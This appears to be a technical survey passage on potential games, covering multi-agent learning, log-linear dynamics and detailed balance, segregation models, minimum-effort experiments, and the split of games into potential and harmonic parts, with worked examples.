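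Leonardos and colleagues ran experiments on a game in which eight agents chose among four places. The agents preferred crowded places, but if more than four gathered in one, everyone's payoff dropped until they had spread out evenly. The agents' choices change the state in this game, so it does not meet the simplest condition for a Markov potential game. The theorem's step size for this game is about 0.00000002, but with steps of 0.0001, all ten runs reached the same equilibrium, in which four agents went to each of the two best places. Runs with steps of 0.001 did not converge consistently.

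If the game has only a weighted potential, the same rate holds up to a constant factor. With an ordinal potential, the agents still approach equilibrium if the potential is differentiable, but the proof gives no rate.

Agents who must estimate the slopes from their own experience need many more steps, of order 1/ε⁶ in the 2021 analysis. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) lowers the data requirement to order 1/ε⁵ if agents learn from ordinary play, and to order 1/ε⁴ if they have a simulator. Its results also cover agents whose goals are not sums of payoffs, such as visiting as many different states as possible, provided the game has a potential.

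Jordan and Kamgarpour study agents who see only noisy signals of their own states and remember a limited number of recent signals and actions. If old information loses its relevance quickly enough, the agents can learn an approximate equilibrium without communicating, and the amount of data they need does not grow exponentially with the number of agents.

### Large populations that plan ahead

Drivers looking for passengers in a city also plan ahead, but each has a negligible effect on the others. Liu and colleagues extend Beckmann's function to such populations. Let xt(s, a) be the share of the population in state s that chooses action a in period t, measured relative to the whole population. Payoffs and transition probabilities may depend on these shares.

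Two conditions guarantee a potential:

- Within each period, the payoffs of all combinations of state and action have symmetric cross-effects, so each period has a potential φ whose slopes are the payoffs.
- Adding people to any combination may change the chances of others moving to a given state, but these changes must cancel out when averaged over the population.

The potential is then the discounted sum φ(x0) + γ·φ(x1) + γ²·φ(x2) + … over a fixed number of periods. Any population behaviour that satisfies the first-order conditions for maximising it is an equilibrium. Ordinary route choice meets the second condition because the road a driver takes determines the next junction, however many others take it.

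Competition for passengers can violate the second condition. Suppose a share x of taxi drivers goes to the airport, where each finds a passenger with probability 1 − x and, if successful, earns 1 in the next period. The others take a job in town that pays 1/4 immediately. With no discounting, drivers are indifferent when 1 − x = 1/4, so in equilibrium three quarters of them go to the airport.

The payoffs here are constants, so their cross-effects are zero and the first condition holds. The sum of the two periods' potentials is (1 − x)/4 + x(1 − x), which is highest at x = 3/8, half as many drivers as in equilibrium. The airport is then worth 5/8 and town is worth 1/4. The sum includes each additional driver's effect on the other drivers' chances, which an individual driver ignores.

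Liu and colleagues prove that if only the payoff condition holds, maximising the sum still gives an approximate equilibrium. In each state, any two actions that people use differ in value by at most some ε. In the taxi example, ε is 3/8.

The paper also gives two upper bounds on ε. One can calculate the first before solving the problem, from the range of the payoffs, the number of periods and states, and how strongly actions and crowds affect transitions. This bound is zero if crowds do not affect transitions. In the taxi example it is 2, which is useless because the two choices can never differ in value by more than 3/4. The second bound uses the solution, which assigns a shadow price to being in each state, and in the taxi example it is exactly 3/8. The first bound was also much looser than the second in the paper's experiments, which had six states, six actions and ten periods.

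This kind of approximate equilibrium compares only actions that some people already use. If everyone in a state does the same thing, ε is zero there, even if each of them would gain a great deal by switching to an action that nobody uses. A small ε is therefore convincing only if the unused actions have also been checked.

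## Noisy choice and detailed balance

Agents who accept only improving moves stop at the first pure equilibrium they reach, which can depend on where they start and who moves first. Real people make mistakes, or care about things that a model leaves out. Agents who sometimes make a move that lowers their payoff never settle permanently, but in a game with an exact potential P, the share of time they spend at each profile depends only on P and the amount of noise.

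### Log-linear learning

The standard model of such choices in game theory goes back to Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction*, who studied large populations in which each agent interacts directly with only a few neighbours. In log-linear learning, the same steps repeat in every period:

1. Chance picks one of the n agents, each with probability 1/n.
2. This agent, i, takes the others' current strategies o as given and works out its payoff ui(a, o) from each of its own strategies a.
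3. It chooses strategy a with probability exp(β·ui(a, o)) / Σb exp(β·ui(b, o)).

The parameter β measures rationality. At β = 0 the agent chooses uniformly at random, and at a very high β it almost always plays a best reply. If the payoff of strategy a is 1 higher than that of b, the agent is e^β times as likely to choose a.

Suppose two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare. A hare is worth 3 and takes one hunter. A stag is worth 5 to each hunter but takes both, so a lone stag hunter gets nothing. Both hunting hare and both hunting stag are equilibria. Let the potential P be 0 when both hunt hare. A hunter who switches to stag alone loses 3, so P is −3 when only one hunts stag. If the other follows, that hunter gains 2, so P is −1 when both hunt stag.

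| Profile | P | Share of time at β = 1 | Share of time at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt hare | 0 | 68.1% | 95.2% |
| Only hunter 1 hunts stag | −3 | 3.4% | 0.01% |
| Only hunter 2 hunts stag | −3 | 3.4% | 0.01% |
| Both hunt stag | −1 | 25.1% | 4.7% |

Each share is exp(βP) for that profile divided by the sum of exp(βP) over all profiles. To prove this, let s and t be profiles that differ only in agent i's strategy, which is a in s and b in t. The agents move from s to t if chance picks i and i chooses b, and from t to s if chance picks i and i chooses a. The factor 1/n is the same in both directions. So is the sum in the denominator, because it runs over all of i's strategies, whichever one i is using now. Therefore

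prob(s → t) / prob(t → s) = exp(β·(ui(b, o) − ui(a, o))) = exp(β·(P(t) − P(s))),

where the second step uses the definition of an exact potential. It follows that

exp(βP(s))·prob(s → t) = exp(βP(t))·prob(t → s).

If the profiles have probabilities proportional to exp(βP), moves from s to t are as frequent as moves from t to s. This holds for every pair of profiles, so the probabilities stay the same from one period to the next. The probabilities converge to these values from any starting profile, because some sequence of revisions leads from any profile to any other and an agent may keep its strategy. In the hunters' game at β = 1, hunter 1 leaves the profile where both hunt hare in 1.6 percent of all periods and returns to it in another 1.6 percent.

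Physicists call this pairwise balance "detailed balance". The same distribution describes a physical system with energy −P and temperature 1/β. *Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games* (2012) notes that log-linear learning in a potential game is the same random process as Glauber dynamics, which physicists use to model magnets.

If agents form a network and each agent's payoff depends only on its own and its neighbours' strategies, then under the distribution, the strategies of any two agents who are not neighbours are independent given everyone else's strategies. Babichenko and Tamuz (2014), in *Graphical Potential Games*, also proved the converse, that every distribution that has this property and gives every profile positive probability comes from the potential of such a game.

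### Forward and backward round a loop

With or without a potential, the probability of a unilateral deviation divided by the probability of its reversal equals exp(β × the mover's gain). Multiplying these ratios along a loop gives

(product of forward probabilities) / (product of backward probabilities) = exp(β × loop sum).

By Kolmogorov's criterion, a random process of this kind has detailed balance exactly when the two products are equal for every loop. For any positive β, this requires every loop sum to be zero, so log-linear learning has detailed balance if and only if the game has an exact potential.

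One can also prove the "only if" part directly. If detailed balance holds and π(s) is the long-run share of time spent in profile s, then whenever one agent's move takes s to t, π(t)/π(s) equals exp(β × the mover's gain). So (ln π)/β changes by exactly the mover's gain, which makes it an exact potential. An observer who knew β and that detailed balance held could work out P, up to an added constant, from how often each profile occurs.

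You cannot tell from the shares alone whether detailed balance holds. In matching pennies, each of the four profiles has a long-run share of one quarter, as in a game where no choice makes any difference. But the loop sum in matching pennies is 8, so at β = 1 a lap in the direction of the gains is e⁸ (about 3,000) times as likely as the same lap in reverse, and the agents go round about once every ten periods. Szabó and colleagues describe the matching-pennies part of a game as the driving force of this circulation. If that part is small, the game behaves much like one with a potential. Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo found this for several kinds of learning in *Dynamics in near-potential games* (2013).

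In *Equilibrium Concepts for Social Interaction Models*, Blume and Durlauf compare several models of how people influence each other's choices. They find that Gibbs equilibria, unlike the other kinds they consider, typically do not exist, because they require agents to be very similar.

A version of the result also holds for strategies that vary continuously. Suppose each agent moves its strategy xi at a rate equal to its incentive gi, plus random shocks with variance σ² per unit of time. The incentives move the probability density p at the rate p·gi, while the shocks spread it out at the rate (σ²/2)·∂p/∂xi. These flows cancel only if gi = (σ²/2)·∂(ln p)/∂xi for every agent, which makes the incentive field the gradient of (σ²/2)·ln p. This function then equals the potential P up to a constant, so the density is proportional to exp(2P/σ²). Anderson, Goeree and Holt prove in *Noisy Directional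 Learning and the Logit Equilibrium* that this kind of adjustment is stable in all potential games. *A Gibbsian approach to potential game theory* (2005) applies it to Cournot competition and finds no phase transition (an abrupt change in collective behaviour) unless firms compete more strongly with nearby rivals.

### Different units and different rationality

An ordinal potential does not guarantee detailed balance. When one agent in the prisoner's dilemma counted its payoffs in half-dollars, the loop sum became −1, so the ratio of forward to backward probabilities is e^(−β) instead of 1. The choice rule depends on payoffs only through their product with β, so giving agents different rationality parameters has the same effect as giving them different units. If each agent has its own βi, detailed balance holds exactly when the βi are the weights of a weighted potential.

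Without detailed balance, noise may favour an equilibrium other than the one with the highest potential. Suppose that two agents each choose A or B and get nothing if they differ. If both choose A, agent 1 gets 2 and agent 2 gets 14. If both choose B, they get 3 and 6. With weights of 4 and 1 on their payoffs, the game has a weighted potential that is 8 when both choose A and 6 when both choose B. But agent 1 loses 2 by leaving A, while the smallest loss from leaving B is 3. Once one agent has left, the other is about as likely to follow as the first is to return. If both agents have the same β, they are therefore more likely to leave A than B, and at β = 3 they spend about 20 times as long at B as at A.

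Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010) showed in *The logit-response dynamics* that the selection of the potential's maximum does not extend beyond exact potential games. They also found that low noise still leads to equilibria in games with a best-response potential. Later work added a condition to this result, for example that every best reply be unique.

### When everyone revises at once

In log-linear learning, only one agent revises at a time. If the two drivers who want to be on the same side of the road instead both revise in every period, they spend a quarter of their time at each of the four profiles, whatever β is. They are therefore on opposite sides half the time, although the potential is highest when they are on the same side. When they are on opposite sides, both tend to switch, which leaves them on opposite sides again. If they sometimes revise alone, low noise (high β) does bring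 them to the same side.

Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2012), in *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local Interaction Games*, showed that when everyone revises at once, a game keeps detailed balance if and only if it consists of two-agent potential games between neighbours on a network, with each agent using the same strategy in all of its games. A game in which three agents' payoffs depend on all three choices together can have an exact potential and still lose detailed balance.

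Simultaneous revision changes the distribution even when detailed balance still holds. For the two hunters at β = 1, it lowers the share of time that both hunt hare from 68 to 51 percent and the share that both hunt stag from 25 to 8 percent, while the share that they choose differently rises from 7 to 41 percent. The average number of hunters who choose hare is 1.43 with or without simultaneous revision. Auletta and colleagues proved that such averages agree whenever the agents can be split into two groups with links only between the groups, as two agents always can.

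### Who lives next to whom

In 1971 Thomas Schelling showed that mild preferences for neighbours of one's own group can produce complete segregation. Researchers long had to study such models by simulation, but Grauwin, Goffette-Nagot and Jensen (2009), in *Dynamic models of residential segregation*, solved a version in which a city is divided into separate blocks and everyone in a block has the same neighbourhood. At each step, a resident and an empty flat are picked at random, and the resident moves to the flat with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β × gain)). The probability of a move divided by that of its reversal is again exp(β × gain), so if there is a potential, the long-run shares are proportional to exp(βP).

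A potential exists if, for a red and a green resident with the same neighbours, one more green neighbour changes the red resident's satisfaction as much as one more red neighbour changes the green resident's. This is symmetry of cross-effects again, and it means that if people enter an empty block one at a time, their satisfactions on arrival add up to the same total whatever order they come in, as in Rosenthal's argument for roads. Summing these totals over all blocks gives P.

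Suppose people are satisfied if at least half of their neighbours belong to their own group. One more green neighbour makes a red resident dissatisfied exactly when the two colours are balanced, and one more red neighbour does the same to a green resident, so a potential exists. Apart from a constant, it is half the sum, over all blocks, of the absolute difference between the numbers of red and green residents. Low noise therefore produces complete segregation, even though everyone would be equally satisfied in evenly mixed blocks. When the groups are equally large, this potential is proportional to the dissimilarity index, a measure of segregation that Duncan and Duncan proposed in 1955.

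A threshold of one third fails the test. A red resident with one red and two green neighbours is satisfied, but would become dissatisfied with one more green neighbour. A green resident with the same neighbours would stay satisfied with one more red neighbour.

*Competition between collective and individual dynamics* (Grauwin, Bertin and colleagues, 2009) models a city with one group of people. Their satisfaction rises from 0 in an empty block to 1 in a half-full one, then falls to m in a full one. The city is half full, so everybody could have a satisfaction of 1. For large blocks, the potential P is proportional to the sum over blocks of the area under the satisfaction curve from zero to the block's density.

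With m = 1/2, this area is 0.25 for a half-full block and about 0.549 for a block at density 0.866. The denser block houses as many people as 1.73 half-full blocks, whose areas add up to only 0.433. The potential is thus highest when some blocks are about 87 percent full and the rest are empty, which leaves each resident with a satisfaction of 0.63. A simulation of 36 blocks ended with about 20 occupied blocks at a mean density of 0.9. The process starts when somebody leaves a half-full block by mistake. Those who stay become slightly less satisfied and more likely to leave, and the block empties.

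Grauwin and colleagues also let residents put a weight α on the effect of their move on everyone else's satisfaction. Half-full blocks survive at low noise once α exceeds 1/(3 − 2m), which is one half in this example.

In *Socioeconomic agents as active matter in nonequilibrium Sakoda-Schelling models*, Zakine, Garnier-Brun and colleagues (2023) model the overlap between real neighbourhoods by letting each resident respond to the density around their own home. They use an example with three residents on a street of five houses to prove that detailed balance then fails for most non-linear preferences. In a version of their example, a resident's satisfaction is 1 if exactly one adjacent house is occupied and 0 otherwise.

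| Move | Occupied houses after the move | Mover's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3 | |
| From house 2 to house 5 | 1, 3, 5 | 0 |
| From house 3 to house 2 | 1, 2, 5 | 1 |
| From house 5 to house 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 |

The same houses are occupied as at the start, and who lives in which doesn't matter because everyone has the same preferences. The gains add up to 2, so the moves are e^(2β) times as likely in this order as in reverse. If satisfaction were the number of occupied adjacent houses, the gains would be −2, 1 and 1, which add up to 0. They would also add up to 0 for any preferences if houses 1 to 3 formed one block and houses 4 and 5 another. Linear preferences or fixed blocks therefore restore a potential.

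Losing the potential did not change the main outcome. In simulations where people liked a density of 0.5 best and the whole city had that density, they still crowded together at about 0.58 and left other areas empty. In some simulations with two groups, both groups wanted a moderate density of group A around them, but members of A disliked having members of B nearby. For some parameter values the groups settled in separate areas, and for others clusters of people moved chaotically through the city without end. Detailed balance would rule out such lasting motion, but the motion does not always occur without it.

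### Which equilibrium low noise selects

As β rises, the agents come to spend almost all their time in the profile with the highest P. For the hunters, this is the equilibrium in which both hunt hare, although both would be better off hunting stag. If each hunter thought the other equally likely to do either, stag would be worth 2.5 on average and hare 3. In a symmetric game with two agents and two strategies, the equilibrium with the highest potential is always the one whose strategy does best against an opponent equally likely to play either. Game theorists call this equilibrium risk-dominant.

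Low noise also makes selection slow. At β = 5, a hunter who revises while both hunt stag switches to hare with a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and half the time that hunter returns to stag before the other follows. The pair therefore stays with stag for about 44,000 periods on average. For agents who revise once a day, that is about 120 years, so their starting point may matter more than P.

In some potential games, every equilibrium maximises the potential P, so there is no lower-potential equilibrium to rule out. Ui (2004), in *Discrete Concavity for Potential Games*, proves that this holds if, between any two profiles that are two steps apart, some profile has a higher P than the lower of the two, or at least the same P if theirs are equal. In Ui's example, two agents both receive −x1² − x2² + x1·x2 + x1/3 + x2/2. If they may choose any number from 0 to 1, the only equilibrium is (7/18,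 4/9). If they may choose only 0 or 1, the condition fails. Both (0, 0) and (1, 1) are equilibria, with potentials of 0 and −1/6, and the two profiles between them have lower potentials, −1/2 and −2/3.

The potential's maximum can also be justified without assuming that agents make mistakes. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris called an equilibrium robust if the game still has an equilibrium close to it whenever agents have a small chance of having different payoffs and are unsure about each other's. In 2001 Ui proved that in a potential game, the unique maximum of P is robust if each agent with different payoffs has a strategy that is best whatever the others do.

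In the hunters' game, doubt favours hare because hunting hare is best for anyone who thinks the other is more than 40 percent likely to do the same. Suppose a rare kind of hunter always hunts hare. Anyone who thinks there is an even chance of facing that kind will hunt hare too, as will anyone who thinks there is an even chance of facing such a doubter, and so on. Stag cannot spread this way because it requires 60 percent confidence that the other will hunt stag. In 2005 Morris and Ui extended the result to sets of equilibria, using generalised potentials that also exist in some games without an exact potential.

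### Minimum effort

In a minimum-effort game, the lowest effort in the group determines what everyone gets, as when a team cannot leave until its slowest member is ready. Agent i's payoff is

ui = min(e1, …, en) − c·ei,

where the cost c of effort lies between 0 and 1. Any common level of effort is an equilibrium. Raising one's own effort alone costs c and gains nothing, while lowering it by 1 saves c and loses 1. All agents prefer the equilibrium with the highest effort.

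The minimum is common to all agents, and each agent's cost depends only on its own effort, so the potential is

P = min(e1, …, en) − c·(e1 + … + en).

P is lower whenever somebody works harder than the minimum, so its maximum is at a common effort e, where P = e·(1 − nc). The highest effort maximises P if nc is below 1, and the lowest does if nc is above 1. Log-linear learning with low noise thus leads to high effort only if the group size n or the payoff c lost per unit of effort is small enough to keep nc below 1, although neither n nor c affects the set of equilibria.

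John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published the best-known test in 1990. Groups of 14 to 16 students chose a number from 1 to 7 in each of ten rounds, and learned only the group's lowest number after each round. Each student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number, minus 10 cents times their own. If everyone chose 7, they earned $1.30 each, and if everyone chose 1, they earned 70 cents each. In units of 20 cents, c was 1/2, so nc ranged from 7 to 8.

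In the first round, 33 of the 107 students chose 7. From the fourth round on, the lowest number was 1 in all seven groups, and by the tenth round 72 percent of students chose 1. When the experimenters then removed the cost of effort, which lowers nc to 0, nearly everyone moved to 7. Both results agree with the potential. But the lowest number in each group fell to 1 within a few rounds, much faster than rare mistakes would have brought it down, so the experiment supports the predicted outcome more than the process assumed to produce it.

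Van Huyck and colleagues also had students play in pairs, which makes nc equal to 1 and gives all seven equilibria the same potential. Of the 14 pairs that stayed together, 12 reached 7, the highest equilibrium. The potential cannot explain this result. Partners who meet repeatedly can accept a loss in one round to encourage each other in the next, and log-linear learning does not include such planning.

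Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt avoided this problem in a 2005 experiment by matching students with a new random partner in each of ten rounds. Each student chose an effort between 110 and 170 cents and earned the lower effort of the pair minus c times their own. P is highest at 170 when c is 0.25 (nc = 0.5) and at 110 when c is 0.75 (nc = 1.5). The best reply to a known effort is to match it in both cases, so a theory based only on best replies predicts no difference. In the last three rounds, average effort was 159 with c at 0.25 and 126 with c at 0.75. Each average was closer to the effort that maximizes P but did not reach it, as expected if players' choices remain noisy.

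## Measuring how far a game is from a potential game

A game either passes the loop test or fails it, and games with randomly drawn payoffs almost always fail. But some fail by much more than others. The prisoner's dilemma in which one agent counts in half-dollars has a loop sum of −1, while matching pennies has a loop sum of 8. To distinguish a game that is nearly a potential game from one that fails completely, we can find the function that best fits the agents' gains and measure the part of those gains it doesn't fit.

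### Three parts of a game

Each arrow between profiles is again labelled with the mover's gain. For any function φ of the profile, the error on an arrow is the difference between this gain and the change in φ. When φ minimizes the sum of the squared errors, the slope of the sum with respect to φ's value at each profile is zero, which means that the total error flowing into each profile equals the total flowing out. The part of the gains that φ leaves out therefore circulates among the profiles, like water in a closed system of pipes.

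Candogan and colleagues call the changes in φ the potential part of the game and the circulating remainder the harmonic part. A third part consists of the terms in each agent's payoff that the agent cannot affect, which do not appear in the arrows. Every finite game splits into these three parts in exactly one way, and it has an exact potential if and only if its harmonic part is zero.

A game with three agents and ten strategies each has 3,000 payoffs. Describing them takes 999 free numbers for the potential part, 300 for the terms that an agent's own choice cannot affect, and 1,701 for the harmonic part, one for each independent equation in the test for an exact potential.

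Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors the winner takes 2 from the loser when paper beats rock and 1 otherwise. The harmonic part is ordinary rock-paper-scissors with a stake of 4/3. The potential part pays each player 1/3 for choosing paper and −1/3 for choosing rock, whatever the opponent does. The third part pays each player 1/3 if the opponent chooses rock and −1/3 if the opponent chooses paper. Playing paper against rock therefore earns 4/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 2.

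A harmonic game is a game with no potential part, such as matching pennies. Harmonic games almost never have a pure equilibrium. In a harmonic game, the gains from all the single-agent moves away from a profile add up to zero. At a pure equilibrium none of these gains can be positive, so they must all be zero, and every agent must be indifferent among all its strategies given what the others play.

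In a harmonic game, everyone choosing uniformly at random is always an equilibrium. Within the set of profiles where agent i plays strategy a, moves by the other agents stay inside the set. Only agent i's own moves lead out of it, so the gains from these must add up to zero. When the others choose uniformly at random, strategy a therefore earns as much on average as agent i's strategies do overall. The same holds for every other strategy, so agent i has no reason to prefer one.

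A game made up of interactions between pairs of agents can be split into potential and harmonic parts one pair at a time. *Priority Coordination Games* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) first removes the part of each payoff that depends on only one agent's choice, as Sandholm's test does. The average of the two agents' remaining payoffs is the potential part, and each agent's difference from that average is the harmonic part. In the road-sharing game at the start, driver s loses 2 by sharing a road with d1, who is unaffected. The potential part makes both lose 1 when they share a road, and the harmonic part makes s lose 1 and d1 gain 1. When d1 and d2 share a road, d1 loses 1 and d2 gains 1, so the average is zero and their interaction is entirely harmonic.

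### Who goes first

Lin and colleagues study vehicles at an intersection without signals. Each vehicle announces a priority level, and vehicles on conflicting paths cross in order of level, highest first. A fixed rule breaks ties. Each vehicle loses 1 for every conflicting vehicle that crosses before it.

The smallest such game has two conflicting agents and two levels, low and high, and agent 1 goes first if they tie. Suppose both start low. Agent 2 gains 1 by raising its level, because it now goes first. Agent 1 then gains 1 by raising its own, because it wins the tie. When agent 2 and then agent 1 return to low, neither agent's payoff changes, because agent 1 still goes first. The gains around this loop sum to 2, so the game has no exact potential.

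The best-fitting function φ is half the number of agents on the high level, so every raise has a potential part of 1/2.

| Raise | Gain | Potential part | Harmonic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2, while agent 1 is low | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Agent 1, while agent 2 is high | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Agent 1, while agent 2 is low | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Agent 2, while agent 1 is high | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 |

Define the harmonic share as the sum of the squared harmonic parts divided by the sum of the squared gains. Here it is 1/2.

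With more agents and K levels, an agent that raises its level by ℓ gains 1 for each conflicting agent it overtakes. The raise overtakes a given conflicting agent at exactly ℓ of that agent's K possible levels. If an agent has d conflicts, the potential part of its gain is therefore dℓ/K, the number it would overtake on average if the others chose their levels at random. The harmonic part is the difference between the actual number and this average. Summed over all possible moves, the squared averages are proportional to d² and the squared differences to d, with the same constant. If every agent has d conflicts, the harmonic share is therefore d/(d² + d), or 1/(d + 1).

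If agents have different numbers of conflicts, the share is at least 1/(d + 1), where d is the most conflicts any one agent has. It does not depend on the number of levels or on which agent the rule favours in each tie. At a two-lane intersection with four vehicles turning left and four going straight, each vehicle conflicts with four others, and the share is one fifth.

The harmonic share limits how well any common objective can predict the agents' choices. In log-linear learning, the log-odds between two strategies are β times the payoff gain from switching between them. If every possible move is weighted equally, a model that replaces these gains with changes in a single function fails to explain at least the harmonic share of the squared log-odds. But highly rational agents spend most of their time near equilibria, and the error at the profiles they visit can be smaller.

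### Improving moves that end and noise that circulates

In priority games, the harmonic part cannot make improving moves cycle. Raising its level never moves an agent back in the order, so an agent can strictly gain only by raising its level. Every improving move therefore increases the sum of all levels, which makes that sum a generalised ordinal potential. With N agents and K levels, a sequence of improving moves has at most N(K − 1) steps. If a fixed ranking of the agents decides ties, all pure equilibria put conflicting vehicles in the same order, with the higher-ranked one first. The smallest game still has no ordinal potential, because its loop of moves contains two gains and no losses.

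Noisy agents do circulate. Lin and colleagues prove that when β is close to zero, log-linear learning spends time at each profile in proportion to exp(βφ), up to an error of order β², and that the net flow of moves along each arrow is proportional to the arrow's harmonic part. The harmonic part therefore shows up in the direction of travel, not in the share of time spent at each profile. Both results hold for any payoffs, as long as all agents have the same number of strategies and are equally likely to revise. If some agents revise more often, the squared errors used to choose φ must be weighted by each agent's chance of revising. In the smallest priority game at β = 0.1, the agents complete about one net lap every 320 periods.

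The agents keep cycling as β rises, even though every sequence of improving moves ends. In two of the four steps, the agent who revises is indifferent between levels and so lowers its level half the time. The other two steps then raise the payoff of the agent who moves. In the limit of perfect rationality, the agents spend 80 percent of their time at the two equilibria but still complete the cycle once every 20 periods on average.

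Lin and colleagues measure this circulation by its entropy production, which shows how easily an observer could tell a recording of the play from the same recording run backwards. For low β it is proportional to β² times the number of conflicts. They compare four layouts for eight vehicles with three levels:

| Layout | Conflicts | Harmonic share | Entropy production divided by β² |
|---|---|---|---|
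| Four separate pairs | 4 | 1/2 | 0.074 |
| A ring, each in conflict with two neighbours | 8 | 1/3 | 0.148 |
| One vehicle in conflict with all the others | 7 | 1/5 | 0.130 |
| The open intersection | 16 | 1/5 | 0.296 |

The layout with the largest harmonic share has the least circulation. The harmonic share measures circulation relative to the incentive to raise one's level, and conflicts that share a vehicle add to that incentive. Predicting how much the agents will circulate therefore requires the absolute size of the harmonic part. The formula for entropy production is also accurate only at low β. For the open intersection, the actual entropy production is 99 percent of the predicted value at β = 0.1 and 42 percent at β = 1.

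### Can better payoffs remove the harmonic part?

The results so far assume that an agent loses the same amount for each place it drops in the order, but a designer might try another scale, such as a prize for first place only. Lin and colleagues prove that when all N agents conflict with one another, the harmonic share is at least 1/N for every payoff that depends only on an agent's place and is not the same for all places. Among these payoffs, only those with equal steps between places reach 1/N.

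The proof is simplest when agents can choose any level between 0 and 1. The incentives then divide into orders. Order 1 comes from the steps in payoff between neighbouring places, order 2 from the differences between these steps, and so on. The potential share of order m is (N − m)/(mN), and the rest is harmonic. The potential share is largest in order 1, at 1 − 1/N. If the steps are equal, only order 1 is present. With eight agents, the harmonic share is 12.5 percent for equal steps, 14 percent if the loss grows with the square of the number of agents ahead, and 35 percent if only first place counts.

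With a finite number of levels, the theorem requires at least three levels and a fixed ranking of the agents to break ties. With two levels and seven agents, payoff steps of 9, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 1 have a harmonic share of 14.27 percent, just below one seventh. The tie-breaking rule matters much more than the number of levels. If a coin flip breaks the tie in the smallest game, every raise gains 1/2 on average, and the game has an exact potential. With three levels and equal steps, random tie-breaking reduces the sum of the squared harmonic parts by three quarters. A designer who cannot remove the harmonic part by changing the payoffs may therefore be able to shrink it by changing the rules.

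### Guarantees near a potential game

In their 2013 paper on near-potential games, Candogan and colleagues define the distance between two games as the largest difference in the gain from any unilateral deviation. Let δ be the distance from a game to the closest potential game, which can be found by convex optimisation. In one of their examples, with two agents and two strategies each, the gains around the only loop are 6, 4, −8 and 6, which add up to 8. The closest potential game lowers each gain by 2, so δ = 2. In every game of this size, δ is a quarter of the absolute value of the loop sum. In the smallest priority game δ is 1/2, and in matching pennies it is 2.

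Let P be the potential of the closest potential game. At a profile that maximises P, no agent gains by deviating alone in that game, so no agent gains more than δ by deviating alone in the original game. A profile with this property is called a δ-equilibrium.

Candogan and colleagues also show that if agents take turns making improving moves in a game with h profiles, then after some finite time they visit only δh-equilibria. If they can return to a profile that some agent leaves with a gain, that move lies on a closed path of at most h improving moves. In the potential game, the gains along this path add up to zero, and each gain differs from the original by at most δ. The original gains therefore add up to at most δh, and since none is negative, none exceeds δh.

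The factor h makes this guarantee weak except in small games. The eight-vehicle intersection with three levels has 6,561 profiles. Even in the smallest priority game, δh is 2 and no agent can gain more than 1, so the guarantee does not rule out any profile.

Under log-linear learning, the share of time spent at any profile differs from the share proportional to exp(βP) by at most (eˣ − 1)/(eˣ + 1), where x = 2βδ(h − 1). With four profiles (h = 4) and β = 1, δ must be below about 0.033 to keep this bound under 0.1. At low noise, the agents end up at 4δh-equilibria. In the games covered by Lin and colleagues' result for low β, the function φ with the smallest squared errors gives the right shares to first order in β, however large δ is.

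Closeness to an arbitrary game guarantees much less than closeness to a potential game. In another example by Candogan and colleagues, agent 1 always gets 0 from strategy A. From B it gets 1 if agent 2 plays A and θ if agent 2 plays B. Agent 2 gets 1 if both play A, 2 if both play B and 0 if they differ. With θ = 0.01, improving moves end with both at B. With θ = −0.01, agent 1 prefers to leave that profile, and the agents cycle forever, repeatedly reaching a profile where agent 2 can gain 2 by switching. Both games have a δ of about 1, so they are far from any potential game, and a tiny change in one payoff can determine whether the agents settle or cycle.

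### α-potential games

Guo and co-authors extended the idea of a largest error to dynamic games. A game is an α-potential game if there is a function Φ of the profile whose change under any unilateral deviation differs from the deviator's gain by at most α. In a finite game, the smallest such α is δ. Any profile where Φ is within ε of its maximum is an (ε + α)-equilibrium, so α bounds how much more an agent can gain because the potential is only approximate.

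For the linear example, α has a simple formula. If each agent must choose from an interval of length L, the smallest α is

α = |m12 − m21|·L²/4.

The loop around the whole square of strategies has a loop sum of |m12 − m21|·L². The changes in Φ around the loop add up to zero, so Φ must differ from at least one of the four gains by at least a quarter of this sum. A function whose cross-effect is the average of m12 and m21, with suitable terms in each agent's own strategy, never has a larger error, so α equals a quarter of the loop sum. In case B, α is 2 if the intervals have length 2 and 0.005 if they have length 0.1. The game is therefore close to a potential game when the agents can move only a little.

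Etesami (2026), in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*, reports that Guo and co-authors also estimate α for general dynamic games from the asymmetry of second derivatives, the counterpart of m12 − m21. If the agents in a one-shot game share a payoff except for private terms of size at most κ, α is at most 2κ, because a deviation can change a private term by at most that much. In Markov games, α bounds the difference between the change in Φ and the change in an agent's value when that agent changes its policy. Guo and co-authors showed that Markov α-potential games include Markov congestion games, in which the state of the resources changes over time.

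Etesami studies agents who observe the state and their own costs but not the others' actions, and who all learn at the same time. He bounds the average amount an agent could still gain by deviating, and part of this bound shrinks as the learning time T grows. That part is of order T^(−1/4) if agents hold their policies fixed while they collect data, and T^(−2/15) if they update after every observation. Halving it takes 16 times as much learning in the first case and about 180 times in the second.

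The bound also contains terms that further learning cannot remove, which come from α, from bias in the agents' cost estimates, and from how strongly one agent's action affects the next state. In general the term for α can be larger than α, but it equals α if Φ is the discounted sum of some function of the current state and actions, as in the simplest Markov potential games. Etesami also cites work by Plank and Zhang on games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, in which learning converges to exact or only approximate equilibria, depending on how symmetric the interactions are.

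### Does a larger potential part predict convergence?

The guarantees cover games with a small δ. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) studies games at every distance from a potential game. Its measure, potentialness, is the size of the potential part divided by the sum of the sizes of the potential and harmonic parts, where each part's size is the square root of its sum of squares. Potentialness is 1 for a potential game and 0 for a harmonic one. Because of the square roots, a game with a harmonic share of one fifth has a potentialness of 2/3.

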